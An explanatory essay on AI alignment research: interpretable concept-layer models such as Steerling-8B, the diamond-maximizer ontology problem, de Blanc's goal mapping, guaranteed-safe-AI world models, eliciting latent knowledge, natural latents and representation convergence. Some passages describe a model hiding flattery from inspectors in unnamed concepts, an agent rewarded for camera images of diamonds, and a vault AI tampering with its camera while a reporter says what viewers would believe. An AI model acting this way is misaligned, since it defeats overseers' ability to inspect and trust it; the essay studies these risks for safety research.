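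Guide Labs' *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* calls the performance lost by adding a concept layer a "fixed tax". The evidence for this is reasonable but covers a narrower range than the company suggests. The technical report refers to three orders of magnitude of compute, but the largest budget in these experiments was only about 50 times the smallest. The team also extrapolated the results to Steerling-8B, which used about 250 times as much compute as the largest experiment. They predicted an error of 2.61 and the actual error was 2.72, which shows that the performance of models with concept layers is fairly predictable. However, they don't report results for an 8-billion-parameter model trained the same way without a concept layer, which they would need to measure how much performance is lost at this size.

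How much performance a model loses by using concepts also depends on the task. In *Gated Concept Adapters*, Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor (2026) attached small concept layers to existing language models. Their toxicity detector performed similarly to an ordinary one, but their emotion classifier lost accuracy, especially on rare emotions. The version without concepts was also better at ranking candidates for a missing verb when the model had to choose from its whole vocabulary, as it must for every word when writing text.

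### How much of the prediction has a name

Guide Labs describes the concept layer as forcing every prediction "through human-interpretable concepts". The main evidence is a measure called concept contribution, which compares the sizes of the three parts' contributions to a word's score:

(|named| + |unnamed|) / (|named| + |unnamed| + |residual|)

The measure averaged 0.876 after the final training stage. This estimates coverage, but it counts the 101,196 unnamed concepts as well as the named ones. In the toy example, the named concepts contribute 1.7, the unnamed one 1.8 and the residual 0.5, so the measure is 3.5 / 4 = 0.875, while the named concepts' share is only 1.7 / 4 = 0.425. Those numbers are invented, and the real share could be much higher or lower. Madsen and colleagues report only the combined figure, so readers can't tell how much the named concepts contribute.

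The unnamed part can change concept contribution considerably. In one trial with a smaller model, storing the unnamed directions in compressed form lowered concept contribution from about 0.90 to 0.80, while the rating of the named directions stayed the same. The reconstruction loss also trains the unnamed part to capture whatever the labels miss, so total concept contribution can be high even if the named concepts add little to it.

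The formula can also mislead because it ignores signs. If the named concepts contributed +5, the unnamed ones −5 and the residual +1, concept contribution would be 10/11, or 0.91, although the first two cancel out and the final score equals the residual.

An inspector can try to name the unnamed concepts afterward, as researchers do with SAE features. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) describes doing this by listing the words each direction favors most. Some concepts were easy to recognize, such as British spellings, typographical errors, and words for "you" in six languages. A language model rated the named and unnamed concepts about equally crisp. However, on a measure of coherence computed from the model's own vectors, most unnamed concepts scored about 0.20 to 0.30, compared with 0.35 to 0.45 for named ones. The unnamed concepts also lack the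 main advantage of Atlas, a list that stays the same in every run, so two models trained with different seeds could learn different ones.

### Entangled parts and a residual that stayed

For the first two-thirds of the main training run, the independence loss stayed low, so the named and unnamed parts carried mostly separate information. It then rose sharply and peaked around 2.7. Madsen and colleagues attribute the rise to two schedules that overlapped, one hiding more and more of the text, which left the model less to work with, and the other supplying correct labels less often. They had not seen this rise in their smaller trials. If the two parts overlap, an idea such as "baking" may contribute through both its named concept and unnamed ones, so the named contribution understates its influence.

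The final stage reduced the problem, but it returned when the team trained the model to follow instructions.

| Measure | After main training | After final stage | After instruction training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence loss (lower is better) | 1.907 | 1.546 | 2.863 |
| Concept contribution | 0.851 | 0.876 | 0.893 |
| Match between directions and names (1–5) | 3.73 | 3.77 | 3.81 |

The version that people converse with therefore has the highest concept contribution and also the most overlap between its named and unnamed parts.

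The team also tried removing the residual from a smaller model, so that everything had to pass through a concept. This necessarily raised concept contribution to 1, but prediction was worse from the start and never recovered. Accuracy on a test of everyday reasoning was about 31 percent, compared with 36 percent with the residual, so the team kept the residual. Guide Labs reports in its announcement that removing the residual from the finished model has only a small effect on several benchmarks. The two results are compatible because a model may need the residual while it learns and depend on it less later. Throughout training, the program randomly dropped parts of the residual, which trained the model to predict with less of it.

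The most direct test of whether the concepts affect the model's output initially gave poor results. The team took a model from late in the main run, added a concept's direction to its hidden states from a certain layer onward, and checked whether the text turned to that concept. About a third of the concepts never became active, however strongly the team steered. Steering also made the text less fluent, and describing the concept in the prompt gave a better balance of relevance and fluency. So even if every score at a model's last step can be broken down exactly, the model may not respond when someone changes a concept earlier in the computation.

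The team fixed much of this by training the model to respond to such pushes. The model had to activate the right score for each concept and favor that concept's typical words. Steering improved from 1.02 to 1.15 on a 0-to-2 scale that combines relevance and fluency, about the same as prompting had achieved with the earlier model. Because the model was trained for almost the same task, the improved score is better evidence that users can control it than that its concepts already guided what it wrote.

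When the team turned down the concept for academic and commercial publishing by subtracting its direction, the model became more likely to write unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints", because their vectors pointed partly away from that direction. The team now lowers only the scores of words that the concept favors. This gives users cleaner results, but the concept's full effect on the output still includes words that its name doesn't suggest.

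### Can training for readability produce only its appearance?

A forum post, also titled *Steerling-8B*, objects that Guide Labs trained the model on the same signals the company uses to explain it. Members of the forum call this "The Most Forbidden Technique". The worry is that a model trained to look readable may learn to produce acceptable readings while other parts of it determine its output. The post suggests that the concepts credited with an output might have no causal effect on the model's decisions.

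The technical report partly answers this objection by defining an inherently interpretable model. The concepts must be part of the computation that produces the output, and changing one must have the effect that its stated contribution predicts. Steerling-8B meets both conditions at its last step, where removing "baking" lowers the score for "oven". The objection is therefore wrong if it means that the concepts don't affect the output. But these conditions are easy to meet, since any language model with an ordinary output layer will respond just as predictably if someone subtracts a direction from its final hidden state.

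The concept loss rewards scores that correctly describe the text and doesn't penalize a model for having an undesirable concept active, so it doesn't train a model to hide flattery, for example, when the text contains it. That would change if developers followed one of Madsen and colleagues' suggestions for future work and rewarded a model for using some concepts and not others in its decisions. If training penalized a high flattery score, the model could lower the score by flattering less or by carrying the same information in its 101,196 unnamed concepts. An inspector who watched only the named scores could miss the difference.

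A second limitation is that the 32 layers before the bottleneck are as opaque as in any other language model. If the model answers an arithmetic question correctly, the concept layer may show that "multiplication" raised the score of the right number, but not how the model worked it out. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee covers specified questions about the output, not "every neuron or attention head". Their claim about training data is similarly limited. The company's announcement refers to the data that "drove the output", but the technical report says that the system retrieves training passages similar to the output, without showing that they influenced it.

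Ranjbar and colleagues try to explain more of the computation by reading concepts from several layers. To test whether predictions depend on those concepts, they remove the ones that best support a prediction and compare the effect with that of removing the same number at random. The original layers still pass their full activations to one another, so this approach also leaves much of the computation unexplained.

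### Keeping only the concepts a task needs

Reading through Steerling-8B's named concepts once, at ten seconds each, would take about 94 hours. *ANYBOTTLE* (Stammer, Rao et al., 2026) builds much shorter lists for particular tasks. The method starts with an ordinary classifier, which acts as a teacher, and the features of an SAE. Each round looks for inputs on which the current concepts reproduce the teacher's output poorly, finds the parts of those inputs that the teacher relies on but the concepts miss, and adds the feature that best captures those parts. In a test with photographs, one round added a feature for toothed chains, which improved the recognition of chainsaws.

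On news articles with four topics, about 94 concepts gave 90.36 percent accuracy, compared with 90.42 percent for a classifier using 31,477 SAE features. On sentences from medical abstracts, 100 concepts did slightly better than 25,893. The method also orders the concepts so that a classifier can stop as soon as it is confident. The classifier needed two concepts to recognize one photograph of a gorilla but 14 for a difficult photograph of a polar bear.

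A list of 94 concepts is short enough for a person to check every name and notice if the classifier depends on something it shouldn't. But the method picks concepts for reproducing the teacher's behavior, so if the teacher relies on a misleading shortcut, the list will include it. The method also can't select a concept that the SAE missed, and the concepts are named only after training, so their names need the same checks as any other SAE labels. Harder tasks also need longer lists. For skin lesions, the classifier needed 135 concepts to reach 90 percent of its own best accuracy and more than twice as many to reach 98 percent.

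These tasks had between four and 102 possible answers. Steerling-8B chooses among about 100,000 tokens at every position, in text on any subject, so a hundred concepts probably could not replace its list of concepts. Someone inspecting the model for one use, such as sorting medical abstracts, might still need only a small part of that list.

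## The diamond maximizer: keeping a goal fixed when concepts change

Guide Labs fixed Steerling-8B's list of named concepts before training, so the list could not change as the model learned. A system that keeps learning may instead replace its concepts with better ones. If people defined its goal in terms of the old concepts, the goal may no longer refer to anything.

Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, illustrates this with a diamond maximizer. This imaginary agent's only goal is to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. It has unlimited computing power, and its goal seems easy to define, unlike justice or happiness, because the amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. The remaining difficulty is connecting that definition to the agent's model of the world.

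### Carbon atoms in a world without simple atoms

Suppose the agent's programmers know about atoms but not about atomic nuclei. They build its world model as a list of atoms. Each entry gives the atom's type as a number, such as 6 for carbon, and lists the atoms it is bonded to. The agent's goal is then simply to maximize the number of type-6 atoms bonded to exactly four other type-6 atoms.

Later the agent observes experiments in nuclear and quantum physics. A sensible person would conclude that a carbon atom is a nucleus with six protons, surrounded by electrons, and go on counting carbon atoms. Arbital calls this step utility rebinding and reports that nobody has proposed a formula for it.

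An agent that could consider only worlds made of indivisible atoms would find none that directly matched the evidence. The simplest explanation left would be that a giant computer, itself made of indivisible atoms, is simulating quantum physics and sending the results to the agent's camera. The agent would then try to increase the amount of diamond in the world outside that computer. It isn't clear what it would do as a result, but it would place no value on the diamonds in our universe.

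Programmers could avoid this by letting the agent consider any program that predicts its camera images. But then they would have no general way to find diamonds in whichever program predicted best. If they rewarded the agent for camera images of diamonds, it could succeed by putting pictures of diamonds in front of its camera.

Even a sensible rebinding involves choices. An agent that knows about neutrons has to decide whether carbon-14, which has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon but forms the same bonds, counts as carbon. The original definition doesn't cover this because the programmers didn't know the question existed. Arbital compares it to asking how much people should care about chimpanzees, which have some but not all of the mental abilities that people value in one another. Knowing more physics or biology would not settle either question.

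In an unsigned comment below the entry, a reader objects that the problem is an artifact of the example, because writing down a model of the world and pointing to the diamonds in it would never have worked. The reader argues that a realistic system would learn from experience what "diamond" refers to, and could use the same method again when its model of physics changed. This is a fair criticism of hand-written definitions, but the difficulty remains in the learning method, which might connect the word to whatever looks like a diamond.

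### Mapping one model onto another

In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) says an agent faces an ontological crisis when it replaces the model that its goal depends on. He proposes a way to carry the goal over to the new model, for models with a finite number of states. These models give the probability of moving from one state to another after each action, and the probability of each observation in each state.

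The method looks for a map, φ, that converts each state of the new model into probabilities over the states of the old one. The value of a new state s is then an average of the old values, weighted by those probabilities:

new value of s = φ(1|s) × old value of 1 + φ(2|s) × old value of 2 + …

The method chooses φ together with a second map in the opposite direction. With a good pair of maps, either model can be used to approximate the other's predictions. For example, if the agent translates a new state into the old model, predicts the result of an action there and translates that result back, it should get nearly the same answer as the new model gives directly. The two models should also predict similar observations. A program adjusts both maps to reduce the total mismatch, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows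 as they become more different.

In de Blanc's example, an agent believes that it is in a corridor of four squares. It can step left or right, and it sees only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. The best map the program found was approximately:

| Square in the new model | Square in the old model |
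|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with equal probability |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 |

The old goal gave square 4 a value of 1 and the others 0, so the translated goal gives square 5 a value of 1 and the others 0, as most people would expect. If the old goal had been to stand on the second square, the same map would give the new second square a value of 1 and the middle square about 0.5. But nothing in either model shows that standing in the middle is half as good, so someone has to decide what the middle square is worth, as with carbon-14.

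De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and hopes it will start a discussion. The method is too slow for large models, and it assumes that the agent's sensors and possible actions stay the same. It also isn't fully stable, since the program found several different solutions when it started from random maps, and de Blanc used the best of ten runs.

### Fixing the world model in advance

Another response is to define the goal in a world model that people write or audit, and keep that model separate from whatever the AI learns. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose a design with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or gives an upper limit on the probability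 that it fails to. The AI can remain a black box, and its internal concepts can change without changing what the specification means.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each would provide if someone built it successfully:

- Level 0: there is no world model, only assumptions hidden in the training data.
- Level 1: a trained black-box simulator serves as the world model.
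- Level 2: a learned system generates causal models, and people test whether it gives enough weight to models they already trust.
- Level 3: human experts fully audit the causal models.
- Level 4: a proof shows that the model is a sound simplification of the laws of physics.
- Level 5: no model is necessary, because the specification holds in every possible world.

A natural objection is that the world is too complicated for such a model, or that the model's categories may turn out to be wrong, as indivisible atoms did. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a verifier can take errors into account. If the chance that the model is wrong is at most ε at each of n steps, a plan that is safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least

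(1 − ε)ⁿ

With an error rate ε of one in a thousand, this guarantee falls to about 37 percent after a thousand steps. It also requires someone to know ε, which is hard to estimate when the error comes from a missing concept. Physicists who had never heard of neutrons could not have estimated how often neutrons would matter. The proposal calls for world models to represent uncertainty that has no known probability, but a model can do this only for possibilities that its language can describe.

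Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI able to carry out dangerous plans reliably would need an accurate picture of the world, so accurate world models must be possible. That is plausible, but people might still be unable to audit such a model. They concede that readability and accuracy may conflict, especially in models of human behavior, and suggest that a model could allow for a range of human actions instead of predicting one. The proof must then cover the whole range, which makes it harder to obtain.

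Their best reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and in an explicit model those assumptions are at least written down. But some specifications would use neural networks to connect human concepts, such as harm, to physical states. Someone would then have to find out what those networks had learned, which is the problem the explicit model was meant to avoid.

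The main attempt to build such systems is Safeguarded AI, a program at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) that began in 2024 under Dalrymple. ARIA's *Funded projects* puts the program's budget at £59 million and lists teams working on languages for world models, specifications and proofs. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that the program canceled its plan to fund specialized AI for this work because general models were improving faster than expected and would probably acquire the necessary skills.

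In the May 2026 plan *Safeguarded AI*, the program's current director, Ammann, reports that £18 million has moved to building tools. The program had also hoped for international consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind checks of this kind, but she now thinks a timely agreement is less likely. One remaining aim is a "meta-ontology", a common language in which people and AI agents can write and combine many kinds of model. Unlike de Blanc's, these models could have infinitely many states.

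The first applications are in cybersecurity, where earlier results are encouraging. In a US military program, software with formal proofs of correctness withstood sustained attacks by testers, including on a crewed helicopter. But software is a favorable case because people designed the categories that a program uses, so those are less likely to turn out wrong than categories of physics or human behavior. Success with software would not show that an audited world model can cover everything a general-purpose AI might affect.

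### Learning to translate

People could instead let the AI form its own concepts and train a translator from those concepts to human ones. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains why this is harder than it sounds. Its example also involves a diamond, which an AI protects in a vault. One part of the AI, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions. The system then carries out the sequence whose predicted video people would rate highest.

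Some plans are too complicated for people to follow, and one of them might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. The video would still look good. But to predict the video correctly, the predictor's internal calculations must in some sense represent the swap or tampering. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider training a second component, the reporter, to use those calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?"

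They describe two reporters that this training could produce. A direct translator converts the predictor's concepts into human ones. If the predictor had no concept of where the diamond is, only a record of what occupies each point in space, the translator would search those points for the diamond and report whether it was in the vault, in a thief's bag or out of the country. A human simulator ignores most of the predictor's information. It works out what a person watching the predicted video would believe and reports that.

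| What happens | In the training data? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | Yes | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| A thief takes it in full view | Yes | "No" | "No" |
| A thief hides the theft with a fake screen that later rips on camera | Yes | "No" | "No" |
| A thief hides the theft perfectly | No | "No" | "Yes" |

People can label only the cases they understand, and both reporters answer all of those correctly, so training does not favor the translator. If the labels contain mistakes, training will favor the simulator, which reproduces those mistakes.

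Better training data gives only limited help. A person could operate the vault, try to fool the other viewers and then label what really happened. This would penalize a reporter that simulates an ordinary viewer, but not one that simulates a viewer who checks for every trick a person could think of. AI assistants could teach people more science, but training may discover useful patterns with less effort than it takes to explain them, so the predictor could stay ahead of what people understand. People might adopt the predictor's model of the world. In the worst case, that model would contain nothing recognizable as a diamond, so they could use it to predict videos but not to label them.

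Christiano and colleagues also looked for ways to favor the translator during training. They considered rewarding simple reporters, since a simulator needs a whole model of human reasoning. But a translator becomes more complicated as the AI's concepts move further from ours, while the simulator stays the same size. Rewarding fast reporters seemed more promising, because a translator can reuse what the predictor has already computed, but they left open whether it would work.

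Another idea came from a contest the Alignment Research Center held for solutions. A simulator's answers depend only on what the camera shows, so training could reward reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state. *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample in which a simulator uses the internal state as a random number to choose among the stories that fit the video. Its answers would vary, but they still wouldn't reveal what the predictor had inferred.

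This kind of argument shows only that training could produce a human simulator. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) points to evidence that the problem is more than theoretical. For example, language models can often estimate whether their own answers are correct, and probes can find truth-related information without using labels. These findings suggest that models have knowledge they don't reliably express, but they don't show which reporter training would favor. A related worry is that activation oracles may answer from a reconstructed text.

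Christiano and colleagues limit the problem to plain questions with clear answers, so a translator wouldn't need to handle borderline cases, such as whether diamond made of carbon-14 counts as diamond. The translator also couldn't report anything that human concepts can't express, such as the AlphaZero chess ideas that grandmasters struggled to define.

### When a shared concept is guaranteed

Translation would be easier if different minds tended to arrive at the same concepts. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove a theorem about when an agent can be certain that one of its concepts also appears in another agent's model. They represent concepts as latents, which are quantities that a model doesn't observe directly but uses to explain what it does observe. The temperature of a gas, for example, helps explain how its molecules move.

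The theorem concerns two agents, Alice and Bob, and two observations, X₁ and X₂. It assumes that:

- Alice and Bob assign the same probability to every combination of the two observations.
- Each agent's latent, Λ, explains the whole connection between the observations. Once the latent is known, one observation gives no further information about the other. This condition is called mediation:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

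Under these assumptions, Alice can be certain that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent he uses, if and only if hers also satisfies redundancy, which means that either observation alone determines the latent. Wentworth and Lorell call a latent natural if it satisfies both mediation and redundancy.

Suppose a jeweler buys stones in batches that are either all diamond or all glass, and examines two stones from one batch to learn their material and weight. The weights vary independently. Alice's latent is the batch's material. It satisfies redundancy because either stone reveals it, and mediation because, once the material is known, one stone reveals nothing more about the other. Bob classifies batches only by supplier. Suppliers 1 and 2 sell diamond, and suppliers 3 and 4 sell glass. Bob has no concept of diamond, but Alice can recover hers from his classification, because "supplier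 1 or 2" picks out exactly the diamond batches.

Bob can't avoid this by choosing a stranger latent. If his latent did not determine the material, examining the first stone would still tell him something about the second, so his latent would not explain the whole connection. But if Alice's latent combined the material with the exact weight of the first stone, Bob's suppliers would not determine it. Bob could even use one of the observations as his latent, so Alice can count on his latent to determine only what each observation reveals by itself.

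The theorem also holds approximately. Wentworth and Lorell consider two sets of 1,000 flips of a coin with unknown bias. Both sets will usually have the same majority, heads or tails. They calculate that the bias determines this majority to within about 0.12 bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin flip.

This approach's main weakness is that its conditions may not hold. Natural latents don't always exist, and an AI that predicts better than people won't always assign the same probabilities as they do. But the agents only have to agree about the two observations, so a person and a far more capable AI could still share some concepts. The theorem also guarantees that a translation exists without showing how to find it, so it gives no way to tell a direct translator from a human simulator. It doesn't settle Quine's puzzle about rabbits and rabbit parts either, because each determines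 the other, so they count as the same latent under the theorem.

### Do trained networks converge?

Whether real networks arrive at the same concepts is an empirical question. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) proposes that networks trained on different data, including text and images, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, and that larger models and more varied training drive this convergence.

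Much of the evidence came from 1,024 Wikipedia pictures with captions. For each picture, one list contains the ten other pictures whose representations in an image network are most similar to its own. A second list contains the ten other captions whose representations in a language model are most similar to that of the picture's caption. The score is the share of entries that match between the two lists. More capable language models had higher scores with image networks, although neither kind of network had been trained on the other's data.

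Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with much larger collections in *Back into Plato's Cave*. An image network and a language model shared 13.5 percent of their neighbors with 1,024 pictures, compared with about 1 percent expected by chance, but only 0.8 percent with 15 million. Pairs of image networks and pairs of language models still agreed about as well as before, so the size of the collection alone doesn't explain the drop.

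Their explanation is that the small collection tests only broad categories. If it contains few cars, both networks will pick the same ones as neighbors of a car. In a large collection, the image network may pick cars photographed from the same angle, while the language model picks captions about the same model of car. When Koepke and colleagues counted the nearest 1 percent of the collection as neighbors, instead of the nearest ten items, agreement held steady as the collection grew. The networks therefore seem to share broad categories but divide them up differently. The gain in agreement from better language models also leveled off among recent ones.

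Poor captions may account for part of the disagreement. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) points out that a language model's representation of a caption reflects both the scene and the peculiarities of that caption. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) found that newer language models continue the upward trend if the captions are clean and informative, but that agreement between text and image models remains well below agreement between models of the same kind. Koepke and colleagues also tried richer captions, which did not produce agreement on finer distinctions. These results are compatible because agreement can keep rising while remaining coarse.

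The answer also depends on how researchers measure similarity. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) corrected for the effect of network size on some measures. According to Koepke and colleagues, this removed most of the evidence that overall structure converges but left the agreement about near neighbors. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) found that the overall pattern of relations does converge after such a correction, but much less when the measure requires closer agreement about distances. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but says there is no consensus on what the networks are converging to.

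Shared training data and design could also make networks similar. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that they were more alike in how they process input than in the later steps that lead to an answer. On a scale where 1 means identical structure, trained models scored 0.61 and untrained ones 0.86. Untrained networks have learned nothing about the world, so a high score alone isn't evidence that networks represent the world in the same way.

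Networks that agree with one another may also still disagree with people. If an AI shared our broad categories, an inspector could more easily find the part of its model that deals with gems. But the vault's owner needs the AI to distinguish a diamond from a convincing fake the way people do, and the evidence for convergence is weakest for such fine distinctions.
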